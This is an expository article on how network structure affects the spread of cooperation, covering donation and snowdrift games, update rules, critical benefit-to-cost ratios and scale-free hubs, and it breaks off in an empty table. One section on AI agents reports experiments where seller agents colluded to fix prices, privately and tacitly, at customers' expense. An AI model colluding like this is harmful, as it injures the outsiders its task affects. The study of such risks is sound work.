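# How network structure shapes whether cooperation spreads or fragments among many agents

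## Games on networks, and what it means for cooperation to spread

The study of cooperation on networks is about how people, animals, firms or computer programs come to help one another when helping means giving something up and each of them deals with only some of the others. It combines game theory, which describes what each party gains or loses in an encounter, with network science, which describes who encounters whom. Many of the models come from evolutionary biology, where strategies that bring larger gains leave more offspring. The same mathematics fits learning, where such strategies attract more imitators. In this work, "cooperation" means only that an agent gives something up so that a partner benefits, and "defection" means declining to do so.

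### The donation game

In the donation game, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is larger than c. The table gives the payoff to the agent on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player exactly c more than cooperating. Yet two cooperators earn b − c each, while two defectors earn nothing. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The donation game is the simplest example.

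Theorists use a large, well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, as their baseline. If a fraction x of the agents cooperate, a cooperator earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx, so defectors earn c more whatever x is. If strategies gain followers in proportion to how far they out-earn the average, x changes at the rate −cx(1 − x), which is negative as long as both types exist. Cooperation therefore dies out from any starting mixture, and the average payoff falls with it. With b = 3 and c = 1, a population that starts with 90% cooperators sees its average payoff fall from 1.8 to zero.

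Small populations are slightly worse for cooperators, because an agent cannot be its own partner. The payoffs in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) give defectors a lead of c + b/(N − 1) in a population of N agents.

The one weak premise in this argument is that cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often. Suppose cooperators make up a fraction x₁ of a cooperator's partners and a smaller fraction x₂ of a defector's. Cooperators then earn more on average than defectors whenever b(x₁ − x₂) > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, x₁ − x₂ must exceed one third. The tendency of agents to meet their own type disproportionately often is called assortment, and a network can produce it by keeping cooperators next to one another.

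### Four kinds of network

A network, or graph, consists of nodes, which here are the agents, and links between agents that interact. A node's degree, k, is its number of links. The well-mixed population is the special case in which every node is linked to every other. Four other kinds of network are common in the literature.

A lattice is a regular grid, such as a chessboard on which each square is linked to the four or eight squares around it. All nodes have the same degree and all links are local. In the classic random network of the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi, each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, so degrees vary a little around the average. Watts and Strogatz's small-world network lies between the two. It starts as a ring in which each node is linked to its nearest and next-nearest neighbours, and then one end of each link moves, with some small probability, to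 a random node. Most links stay local, but the few long ones make any node reachable from any other in a few steps.

The scale-free network has very unequal degrees. The share of nodes with degree k falls as a power law, k^−γ, so with γ = 3, nodes with twice as many links are eight times rarer. This decline is slow enough that some nodes, called hubs, have very many links. In random and small-world networks, the share falls exponentially, and such nodes hardly occur.

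*Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (Barabási and Albert, 1999) gives the standard account of how hubs grow. Its model starts with a few nodes and adds one at a time. Each new node brings a fixed number of links and, under a rule called preferential attachment, connects to existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a node with a single link. A node's degree grows with the square root of the ratio of the network's age to the step at which the node joined, so a node from step 5 ends up with more than four times the links of a node from step 95. Barabási and Albert also removed preferential attachment and growth in turn. When new nodes attached to existing ones with equal probability, the power-law distribution of degrees disappeared. When the number of nodes stayed fixed, the power law appeared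 early but disappeared as every node became linked to every other.

Barabási and Albert found power-law tails in real data too, with γ of about 2.3 among 212,250 film actors (linked if they had appeared in the same film) and about 2.1 on the web. Such a tail alone does not show that a network grew by preferential attachment. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) reports that networks grown this way differ significantly from random networks with the same power-law degrees. The result of a simulation on Barabási and Albert's model networks may therefore be due to something other than the inequality of degrees.

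### How agents change their behaviour

To make a prediction, a model needs an update rule as well as a network and a game. The update rule determines how an agent changes its strategy after seeing its own and its neighbours' payoffs. Much of the mathematical work uses the death-birth rule. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) describes this rule in both biological and social terms. In the biological version, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap. In the social version, a random agent reconsiders its strategy and adopts that of a neighbour, and is more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. The probability of copying a neighbour depends on that neighbour's fitness, F = 1 + δf, where f is its average payoff per link and δ sets how strongly payoffs affect fitness.

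For example, suppose b = 3, c = 1, and every agent has four neighbours. The agent whose turn it is to update is a defector with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours. Each cooperating neighbour has three cooperating neighbours of its own, so it earns 3 × 3/4 − 1 = 1.25. Each defecting neighbour has one, so it earns 3 × 1/4 = 0.75. With δ = 0.1, a cooperating neighbour's fitness is 1.125 and a defecting neighbour's is 1.075. The agent therefore switches to cooperation with probability 2.25/4.40, or about 51%. If payoffs had no effect, the probability would be 50%.

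Theorists call a tilt of that size weak selection, meaning that δ is close to zero and the game is one small influence on success among many. They assume weak selection largely because it makes the mathematics tractable. The relevant functions become nearly linear, so Allen and colleagues can compute the outcome for any network by solving a system of linear equations. For selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their simulations on four kinds of 100-node network agreed closely with the theory at δ = 0.025 and c = 1, but that agreement may not hold in settings where the payoff is nearly all an agent cares about. More recently, *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) used the same weak-selection expansion.

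Other update rules treat the same neighbourhood differently. The defecting agent in the example has two cooperating neighbours and contributes nothing, so it earns 1.5, more than any of its neighbours. The table shows how several rules from the review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) apply to this agent.

| Update rule | What the agent does | Chance that it turns to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Copies a neighbour, with odds in proportion to fitness | 51% |
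| Death-birth, own strategy included | The same, but its present strategy is also in the draw | 41% |
| Fermi | Picks a random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises smoothly with that neighbour's payoff lead | 22% (at a selection strength of 1) |
| Proportional imitation | Picks a random neighbour and copies it only if it earned more | 0 |
| Copy the best | Copies the top earner nearby, if that earner did better than the agent itself | 0 |
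| Best response | Works out which strategy pays best against its neighbours' present ones | 0 |

The result in the last row holds well beyond this example. In a single round of the donation game, defection always gives a higher payoff, whatever the neighbours do, so agents that maximise their own immediate payoff will defect on every network. In these models, any help a network gives cooperators comes through imitation.

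The choice of update rule can decide the outcome of a game on a network, though it seldom does in a well-mixed population. Under the death-birth rule, an agent vacates its place and its neighbours then compete for it. Under the birth-death rule, a successful agent reproduces and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* summarises results for networks where all nodes have the same degree. According to these results, cooperation can prevail under the death-birth rule if the benefit is large enough, but defection always prevails under the birth-death rule. The 2009 review traced an apparent conflict between two well-known lattice studies to their different update rules. It concluded that population structure has no general influence on such games, because even for one type of network the effect depends largely on the game and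 the rule.

### Four outcomes that "spread" can mean

Researchers who report that a network promotes cooperation may have measured quite different things.

Mathematical papers mostly deal with the fixation probability: the chance that a single cooperator, placed among defectors, ends up with the whole population cooperating. If the game had no effect at all, that chance would be 1/N, since each of the N agents is equally likely to become the common ancestor. (On networks with unequal degrees this holds as an average over starting positions.) Selection favours cooperation, in this sense, when the chance is higher than 1/N. For a network in which every node has degree k, with payoffs averaged over links and death-birth updating, McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, give the approximation

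ρ ≈ 1/N + (δ/2N) × [b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2)].

With 100 agents, b = 6, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population is about 1.2% if each agent has four neighbours, against a neutral 1%. If everyone is linked to everyone, it drops to roughly 0.5%. The four-neighbour network more than doubles that chance, but the cooperator still fails about 99 times in 100, so "favoured by selection" is a much weaker statement than it sounds. The next section covers the critical benefit-to-cost ratio at which selection starts to favour cooperation, but that ratio doesn't fully rank networks. McAvoy and Allen compare two 50-node networks at b = 10 and c = 1. Both favour cooperation, but the one with the higher critical ratio gives a rare cooperator the larger boost.

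Simulation papers more often report the long-run share of cooperators. In the 2009 review, 10,000 agents start at random positions, and in many runs half of them start as cooperators. They play for 10,000 rounds, and the share of cooperators is averaged over the last 1,000 rounds and over 100 runs. A high share shows that cooperation can survive when it is already common, but not that it could have spread from a single cooperator. Nowak and colleagues use a related measure for models with mutation, in which agents occasionally adopt a strategy at random. No strategy can take over permanently in these models, so the measure is which strategy is more abundant on average.

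Neither number measures where cooperation takes place. Suppose there are two groups of 50 agents, and each agent has nine links inside its group and one to the other group. If everyone cooperates within their group and defects on outsiders, nine tenths of all interactions are cooperative. That average looks like success, but cooperation has fragmented because there is none between the groups.

The network itself can also break up if agents can drop links, because they may cut off defectors or strangers until it splits into disconnected parts. Every remaining link could then be cooperative while half the population has no path to the other half. The rate of cooperation does not reveal this split, so researchers have to count the parts or measure the largest one. "Fragmentation" can refer to a split in behaviour or in links, and either can occur without the other.

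### Why the question arises for AI

AI agents, programs in which a model chooses the actions, increasingly deal with other AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide the failures of such systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and list seven risk factors behind them. One is network effects, meaning that small changes in the agents or their pattern of connections can greatly change how the whole group behaves. They expect networks of AI agents to be faster and more densely connected than human ones, and also larger, because software is easy to copy. They suggest that AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems, a form of preferential attachment that could make some of them more central than anyone intended. Since few developers can afford to build the most capable models, many agents may depend on the same few models,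 which would then act as hubs.

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands what makes them go well. In the standard models above, a strategy spreads because one agent copies another, but Anthropic's experiments suggest that agents built on the same model may behave alike from the outset. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of shared work exactly the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Anthropic offers this as an observation rather than a measured rate, and expects more variety from agents with different backgrounds and underlying models.

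Cooperation among some agents can also harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical wholesale costs, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. For the sellers, this is cooperation as in the donation game, since each gives up sales it could win by undercutting and the others benefit. But customers pay for it, and the payoff table leaves them out. If every cooperative act also harms outsiders by an amount h, the total gain is b − c − h. When h exceeds b − c, a network that helps cooperation spread makes the world as a whole worse off. Simpler software may already have had this effect. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted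 price-setting algorithms from 2017 onwards. It found that margins rose by 28% where two stations shared a market, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station.

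## Local clustering and the benefit-to-cost rule

In the donation game, cooperators out-earn defectors only if b(x₁ − x₂) > c, which requires them to meet cooperators more often than defectors do. On a network, imitation alone can produce this difference. An agent that copies a neighbour ends up next to someone with the same strategy, so cooperators gather in patches and receive much of the help that other cooperators give. Theorists call this advantage network reciprocity, and it requires no memory, reputations or ability to recognise cooperators.

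### Cooperators on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known early demonstration in 1992. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* replicates their model. Each agent occupies one square of a grid and plays its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.85 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, since an agent that meets a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. After every round, all agents update at once, each adopting the strategy of the top earner among itself and its neighbours. From most starting positions, the share of cooperators ends up fluctuating around 32%, whereas in a well-mixed population it would fall to zero.

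The payoffs explain why neither side wins. Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it earns 6. The defector across the border touches three cooperators and earns 5.55, so it switches to cooperating and the cooperators advance. But at the corner of a square block of defectors, a defector touches five cooperators and earns 9.25. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns only 9, so the defectors advance there. EvoLudo, a set of online tutorials by the game theorist Christoph Hauert, also describes how clusters of cooperators can expand along straight borders but are vulnerable at corners and ragged edges.

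Clustering does help cooperators survive, but only under a narrow range of conditions. According to EvoLudo, clusters survive under deterministic copying roughly as long as T < S + 5/3. Here T is what a defector earns from a cooperator and S is what that cooperator earns, on a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. In the donation game, this condition becomes b > 4c, where b is the benefit of cooperation and c is its cost. Noise in the copying or in the lattice tends to shrink the range further. Huberman and Glance (1993) found in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* that defection took over the lattice when agents updated one at a time instead of all together.

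### A threshold equal to the number of neighbours

Simulations like these cover one payoff setting at a time. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) looked for a general condition in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*. They found that under death-birth updating and weak selection, selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is greater than the number of neighbours each agent has (k).

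Their reasoning starts with a vacant place and two neighbours competing to fill it, one a cooperator and the other a defector. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The vacant place affects both in the same way, except that only the cooperator pays the cost of helping there. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. It therefore receives b more than the defector but pays c on each of its k links. The difference in their payoffs is b − ck, which favours the cooperator when b/c exceeds k. Cooperation does better on sparse networks because each extra link costs a cooperator another c, while its advantage in cooperating neighbours stays at one.

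Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, on cycles, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks with 100 or 500 agents and average degrees from 2 to 10. The simulations agreed well with the rule, especially in the larger populations. The condition was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the discrepancy was largest on networks with unequal degrees and an average degree of 10.

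They also noted that the rule resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which selection favours helping relatives when b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is genetic relatedness. On a network, 1/k takes the place of r. In their words, "The fewer friends I have the more strongly my fate is bound to theirs." They predicted that people playing one-off games on fixed networks would cooperate more where there are few links. Experimenters have since tested this prediction.

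The figure of "exactly one more cooperator" comes from pair approximation, which tracks how often two neighbours share a strategy and assumes that all larger patterns follow from those pairs. *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (2023) states that this requires a network in which all nodes have the same degree and no path loops back on itself. Lattices are full of loops, so the approximation's good agreement with simulations needed an explanation. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) supplied a rigorous treatment for finite networks.

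### Deriving the threshold

Allen and colleagues later found a formula that covers any network, based on which agents compete with each other. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's strategy can spread when a neighbour dies and leaves its place vacant. The cooperator competes for that place with the dead agent's other neighbours, which are two steps away from the cooperator. Selection therefore favours cooperation if a cooperator earns more, on average, than an agent two steps away.

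To compare those earnings, we need to know how often agents at a given distance share a strategy. Allen and colleagues work this out by tracing the copying backwards. Each agent copied its strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, so a strategy's history is a random walk over the network. If two agents' histories meet, both agents inherited the same strategy from a common source. The coalescence time is the expected time until two such walks meet. Let tₙ be its average for two agents at opposite ends of an n-step random walk. Then t₁ is the average for neighbours, and t₀ = 0 because both walks start at the same agent.

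If the game has no effect on copying, tₙ also equals the expected time that the two agents spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over. Call the time until takeover T. The two agents then share a strategy for a time T − tₙ, which lets us add up the accounts of both competitors:

- The cooperator pays c for the whole time T and receives b from a neighbour for a time T − t₁.
- The agent two steps away pays c for a time T − t₂. Its own neighbour is three steps from the cooperator, so it receives b for a time T − t₃.

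The cooperator comes out ahead if

−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

T cancels, leaving b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. As long as t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The numerator measures how much longer the cooperator pays than its rival does, and the denominator how much longer it receives help.

When all N agents have k neighbours, the times are easy to calculate. Two walks that start at the same node and then move independently take N steps on average to meet again, which gives t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2. A two-step walk returns to its starting point with probability 1/k, and this adds a term to the third time: t₃ = N + N/k − 3. The threshold becomes

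(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With 100 agents and four neighbours each, t₁ = 99, t₂ = 98 and t₃ = 122. t₂ is smaller than t₁ because a quarter of two-step walks end where they began. The threshold is 98/23, or about 4.26. The table shows what happens to the same 100 agents as links are added.

| Neighbours per agent (k) | t₃ − t₁ | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 23 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 8 | 12.25 |
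| 25 | 2 | 49 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 196 |
| 50 | 0 | None |
| 99 (everyone) | −0.99 | None |

At k = 50, the agent two steps away receives help for exactly as long as the cooperator does, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. With more than 50 neighbours, the agent two steps away receives more help than the cooperator, so raising b puts the cooperator further behind, and the formula gives a negative threshold. Selection can then favour spite, which means harming a partner at a cost to oneself, though in the fully connected case the harm must be more than 99 times the cost. If N grows while k stays fixed, the threshold approaches k, as in the 2006 rule.

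This threshold applies to a lone cooperator in any position and to any number of cooperators in random positions, but deliberate placement can change it. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that putting a second cooperator next to the first lowers the threshold, while scattering cooperators at least three steps apart can raise it. On one small network, selection could not favour a lone cooperator however large the benefit, but it could favour a particular group of cooperators once b/c passed 42. On large networks, the threshold is close to k for every arrangement.

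The formula for equal degrees contains only N and k, so it ignores clustering in the network scientist's sense of how often an agent's neighbours are also linked to one another. A lattice and a random network, each with 100 agents and four links per agent, therefore have the same threshold of 4.26. Cooperators gather in clusters on both, but the outcome depends on the chance that a step from an agent to a neighbour is followed by a step straight back, not on triangles of links.

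### Strong ties

That chance can be much higher than 1/k if some links are stronger than others. Suppose an agent picks a partner with probability proportional to the strength of their link, and let p be the probability that this partner, picking in the same way, would pick the agent back. Allen and colleagues show that in large networks where no agent has too much weight, the benefit-to-cost threshold is 1 divided by a weighted average of p. If every agent has k equal links, p is 1/k and the threshold is k, as in the familiar rule.

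If every agent has one close partner, with a link of strength w, and four other neighbours, with links of strength 1, the threshold in a large population is (w + 4)²/(w² + 4). With w = 1 it is 5, as for any five equal neighbours. It drops to 1.9 with w = 10 and to 1.08 with w = 100. The threshold falls because close partners mostly play and copy each other, so what a cooperator gives its partner tends to come back to it, and little reaches the rivals two steps away. The threshold can approach 1 but never reach it, because at b = c cooperation produces no gain to share.

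Strong ties can make cooperation possible even when every agent is linked to every other. In a population of 100 agents grouped into pairs, each agent's link to its partner must be more than 12 times as strong as each of its other links. If it is 100 times as strong, cooperation is favored when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds about 4.1.

A count of contacts can therefore be misleading. Allen and colleagues analyzed records of associations among Grevy's zebras. The network of all recorded associations is so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population, but it could support cooperation when they gave most of the weight to preferred companions. They also computed thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes with equally strong links. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and it became harder as the average degree rose. Degrees alone do not determine the threshold,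 however, since even some six-node networks have identical lists of degrees but different thresholds.

### Local interaction and local copying

The derivation assumes that agents play with their neighbours and also copy them. Allen and colleagues also give a version of the formula with one network for playing and another for copying, so each assumption can be relaxed separately.

If agents copy their neighbours but play with everyone, the threshold is −(N − 1), the same as in a well-mixed population, whatever the copying network looks like. Cooperators still form patches, but their help goes to the whole population, so the patches gain no advantage from it. If agents play only with their neighbours but copy anyone in the population, the threshold is again −(N − 1), at least when all agents have the same number of partners. The help stays local, but the neighbours who receive it are no more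 likely than strangers to be cooperators. Network reciprocity therefore requires agents both to interact sparsely and to copy one another along much the same links.

### Other update rules

Defection always wins the donation game under birth-death updating on networks with equal degrees. Under death-birth updating, an undecided agent chooses a neighbour to copy. Under birth-death updating, a successful agent passes its strategy to a neighbour, so the competition is between a cooperator and a defector that are direct neighbours. As before, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, and only the cooperator bears the cost of helping, so the defector is ahead whatever the size of b. Chen and colleagues proved that no starting arrangement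 of cooperators on such a network can change this.

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the condition becomes b/c > k + 2 if an updating agent can also keep its present strategy, with odds that depend on its own fitness. On a large cycle, where everyone has two neighbours, cooperation therefore needs a ratio above 2 under death-birth updating and above 4 under this rule, while birth-death updating never favours cooperation.

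When selection is not weak, different features of the network matter. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) compares lattices with random networks of the same degree in simulations where half the agents start as cooperators. The lattice had a significant effect only when its clustering coefficient was high, meaning that many of an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another. This is true of 12 of the 28 possible pairs of neighbours on the eight-neighbour lattice and of none on the four-neighbour lattice. Even then, the lattice promoted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when agents copied the top earner nearby, as in Nowak and May's model. So triangles of links, which don't affect the weak-selection threshold, can be decisive when agents respond strongly to payoffs. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008)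 surveyed the full range of two-player, two-strategy games and concluded that the effect of spatial structure is not robust to changes in the update rule, contrary to the common view.

### The snowdrift game

Changing the game can matter as much as changing the rule. In the snowdrift game, a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Clearing it costs c and lets both get home, which is worth b to each. If both shovel, they split the cost and each earns b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither shovels, both earn nothing. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, because shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

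For this reason, cooperation survives even in a well-mixed population. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors, each earning 0.75 on average. Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that a lattice generally lowers the share of cooperators, contrary to what one might expect. *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) demonstrates the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma in interactive simulations.

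The shape of the clusters explains the finding. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators do best deep inside a compact patch. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so compact patches break up and cooperators form thin, branching filaments. Most cooperators then border on defectors, who benefit without doing any of the work. In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary on the finding, Taylor and Day (2004) point to a more general problem. Structure lets cooperators meet each other more often, but it also makes them compete for the same places, which can cancel the gain.

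The review *Evolutionary game theory* found that a lattice affects the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game in similar ways when the update rule is the same. It traced the apparent conflict between Nowak and May's lattice study and Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 study to their different update rules. Nowak and May's agents copied the top earner, while Hauert and Doebeli's used proportional imitation. EvoLudo's *Social Dilemmas* also includes a snowdrift game that settles at 50% cooperators in a well-mixed population, but in which a lattice reduces defectors to small patches.

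The weak-selection theory points the same way. Allen and colleagues extend their result to all two-player, two-strategy games. Applied to the snowdrift game on a large network with equal degrees, it makes a cooperative takeover likelier than a takeover by defectors when

(b − c/2)(k + 1)/(k − 1) > c.

In a large well-mixed population, this requires b > 1.5c, but with four neighbours per agent, b > 1.1c is enough. Under death-birth updating, a sparse network therefore makes cooperation easier in the same game where Hauert and Doebeli found it harder. However, the death-birth result compares chances of takeover, whereas Hauert and Doebeli measured the long-run share of cooperators.

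### Games that change

All the thresholds so far assume fixed payoffs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, extended the coalescence method to games that change from round to round, on any network with equally strong links. They still assumed death-birth updating and weak selection.

When the game changes at random, regardless of behaviour, the variation itself does not help cooperation. The threshold for cooperation falls if games with a large benefit come up more often, and cooperation does best if the richest game is the only one played. Behaviour can also determine the next game, for instance when mutual cooperation leads a pair to a richer game and anything else leads to a poorer one. Zhang and colleagues found that such feedback favours cooperation in donation games, but not in snowdrift games or in public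 goods games, where a cooperator's contribution is divided equally between both players.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback of this kind allowed cooperation to evolve even under birth-death updating, on networks with equal degrees. At the border, a cooperator and a neighbouring defector still receive help from equally many cooperators, but the cooperator now plays some of them in the richer game. The cooperator therefore gains more from the same number of helpers, and a large enough difference covers the cost of cooperating.

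Randomly switching between types of game can also remove the barrier in fully connected populations. If some encounters are donation games and the rest are snowdrift games, cooperation among N agents has a finite threshold as long as the share of donation games is below (2N − 4)/(2N − 1). For 100 agents, that limit is 98.5%, so a small proportion of snowdrift games is enough in principle. More are needed in practice because the required benefit is unrealistically large near the limit.

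## Unequal numbers of links and the scale-free argument

On most of the networks in the previous section, every agent had the same number of links. Many real networks have hubs, and some researchers have argued that hubs do more for cooperation than local clustering does. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco made the best-known case for this in 2005, when they reported that cooperation dominates on scale-free networks even when the temptation to defect is high. Other researchers have reproduced the result, but it depends on several assumptions about how agents earn payoffs, bear the costs of cooperating and copy each other, and it can disappear when one of these assumptions changes.

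### The claim

Santos and Pacheco simulated agents on networks grown by preferential attachment. Half of the agents, chosen at random, started as cooperators. In each round, every agent played all its neighbours and added up its payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, a defector received T against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. Agents then updated by proportional imitation, so the chance of copying a neighbour with a higher total rose with the difference between the two totals.

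Cooperators dominated over the whole range of T from 1 to 2, and they did so in the snowdrift game too. Wu, Xu and Wang obtained the same result for the prisoner's dilemma, with 10,000 agents averaging four links each, in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*

In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) added the stag hunt, in which both players do best when both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who defects. They compared a well-mixed population, networks with slightly unequal degrees and scale-free networks. In all three games, cooperation increased as degrees became more unequal, and the results held for populations of 100 to 100,000 agents.

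In their results, the effect was weakest when S, a cooperator's payoff against a defector, fell below zero. This hurt cooperation on scale-free networks, while a high T did little damage. The 2005 version of the prisoner's dilemma set S to zero, so a cooperator lost nothing by meeting a defector. In the donation game, a cooperator always loses something when it meets a defector, and with b = 3c, T is 1.5 and S is −0.5 on the same scale.

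In 2008, Santos, Pacheco and a co-author extended the claim to public goods games, in which members of a group pay into a pot that grows by some factor and is then shared equally, even with those who paid nothing. On a network, each agent hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours, so a hub with 20 links belongs to 21 groups. Scale-free networks increased cooperation when every cooperator contributed the same total, however many groups it belonged to. The hub then puts 1/21 of its contribution into each group, while an agent with two links puts in a third. The hub therefore receives a share of many pots to which others have contributed far more than it has.

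### How a hub could spread cooperation

The scale-free argument assumes that payoffs add up over links, so well-connected agents, or hubs, can earn more than others. It also assumes that agents copy neighbours who earn more, so strategies pass from hubs to the agents around them. When a hub defects, its neighbours become defectors too, and it loses the cooperators it was exploiting. A cooperating hub gains from each neighbour that copies it.

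In a donation game with b = 3c, a cooperating hub with 20 links, half of them to cooperators, receives 30c and gives up 20c, for a total of 10c. One of its neighbours is a defector with two links, who earns 3c because the hub is its only cooperating partner. If this defector compares itself with the hub under Santos and Pacheco's rule, it switches to cooperation with a probability of about 9%. The hub will not copy the defector, because the hub has earned more. Each neighbour that switches to cooperation adds 3c to the hub's total, which reaches 40c when all 20 cooperate.

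A defecting hub in the same position at first earns 30c from its ten cooperating neighbours, three times the cooperating hub's total, and its neighbours copy it. But each neighbour that switches to defection reduces the hub's payoff by 3c, and once all ten have switched, the hub earns nothing.

The hub's low earnings are not enough to restore cooperation. If one neighbour starts to cooperate again, the hub earns 3c from that neighbour and will only copy a neighbour that earns more than 3c. A cooperator linked to the hub and one other cooperator earns c, but one linked to the hub and four other cooperators earns 7c and can convert the hub. Cooperators therefore need well-connected members near a defecting hub, which is why links between hubs matter.

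A cooperating hub also needs enough cooperating neighbours from the start. If a share x of its k neighbours cooperate, its total payoff is k(bx − c). With b = 3c, this is positive only if more than a third of them cooperate. Below that level, adding links with the same mix of partners increases the hub's loss. The simulations start with half the population cooperating, so a typical hub begins above this level. These simulations show that hubs can preserve and extend cooperation that is already common.

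### Total or average payoffs

If agents compare average payoffs per link, the outcome of the example reverses. The cooperating hub's 10c becomes 0.5c per link and the defector's 3c becomes 1.5c, so the defector no longer copies the hub. If the hub compares itself with the defector, it has a 25% chance of switching to defection.

Wu and colleagues tested this change on the networks that had favoured cooperation, keeping Santos and Pacheco's way of choosing whom to copy but replacing totals with averages. Cooperators no longer dominated, and above T = 1.4 they almost disappeared. When they went back to totals, cooperation again dominated over the whole range. Wu and colleagues also ran the game with averages on a random network where every agent had exactly four links, and the results were broadly similar to those on the scale-free network. Unequal numbers of links alone therefore gave cooperators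 no clear advantage.

The effects of comparing total and average payoffs can be calculated exactly on a star, where one hub is linked to every other agent and the others have no links among themselves. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013) analysed a rule under which a random agent compares itself with a random neighbour and is more likely to copy it the better that neighbour has done. Under weak selection on a very large star, selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds 3 when agents compare totals. When they compare averages, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. For a hub with 20 partners, their formula gives a threshold of about 3.65 when agents compare totals.

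This is a real gain from inequality, because networks where everyone has the same number of links never favour cooperation under such pairwise comparison, according to *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak). On those networks, the choice between total and average payoffs also hardly matters. If everyone has four links, every total is four times the average, so using totals only makes payoffs count four times as much.

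Maciejewski and colleagues explain that when agents are compared by total payoff, they all play the same game but some play it more often. When they are compared by average payoff, they in effect play different games. A benefit of b from one partner raises the average of an agent with one link by b, but that of an agent with 20 links by only b/20. A hub with many profitable interactions can therefore look less successful than a partner with very few.

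A hub's total payoff may not include games with all its neighbours, because it may not have time to play them all before it or a neighbour next reconsiders its strategy. To allow for this, Maciejewski and colleagues ran simulations in which a randomly chosen agent either plays one neighbour or reconsiders its strategy. An agent that copies a neighbour starts again with a payoff of zero. When there were few interactions between updates, networks with unequal degrees supported more cooperation than those with equal degrees. When there were many, both kinds of network supported almost the same amount.

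Inequality also develops on a lattice. Some agents happen to play more often and accumulate large payoffs, which makes them less likely to copy anyone. They keep these payoffs and go on adding to them, so they end up in a position like a hub's even though they have no more links than others.

### The cost of keeping a link

Even if agents compare total payoffs, a hub's advantage depends on its links earning more than they take to maintain. Masuda's *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* subtracted an amount h from every agent's payoff for each link in each round, whatever the partner did, again on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1. The simulations used 5,000 agents with an average of eight links, either on a scale-free network or on a random network where everyone had exactly eight.

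The charge does not change the game between two partners, since each pays h whether it cooperates or defects. It also made no difference on the network with equal degrees, because everyone paid the same total. But on the scale-free network, hubs paid far more than others.

| Charge per link (h) | Effect of the scale-free network in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
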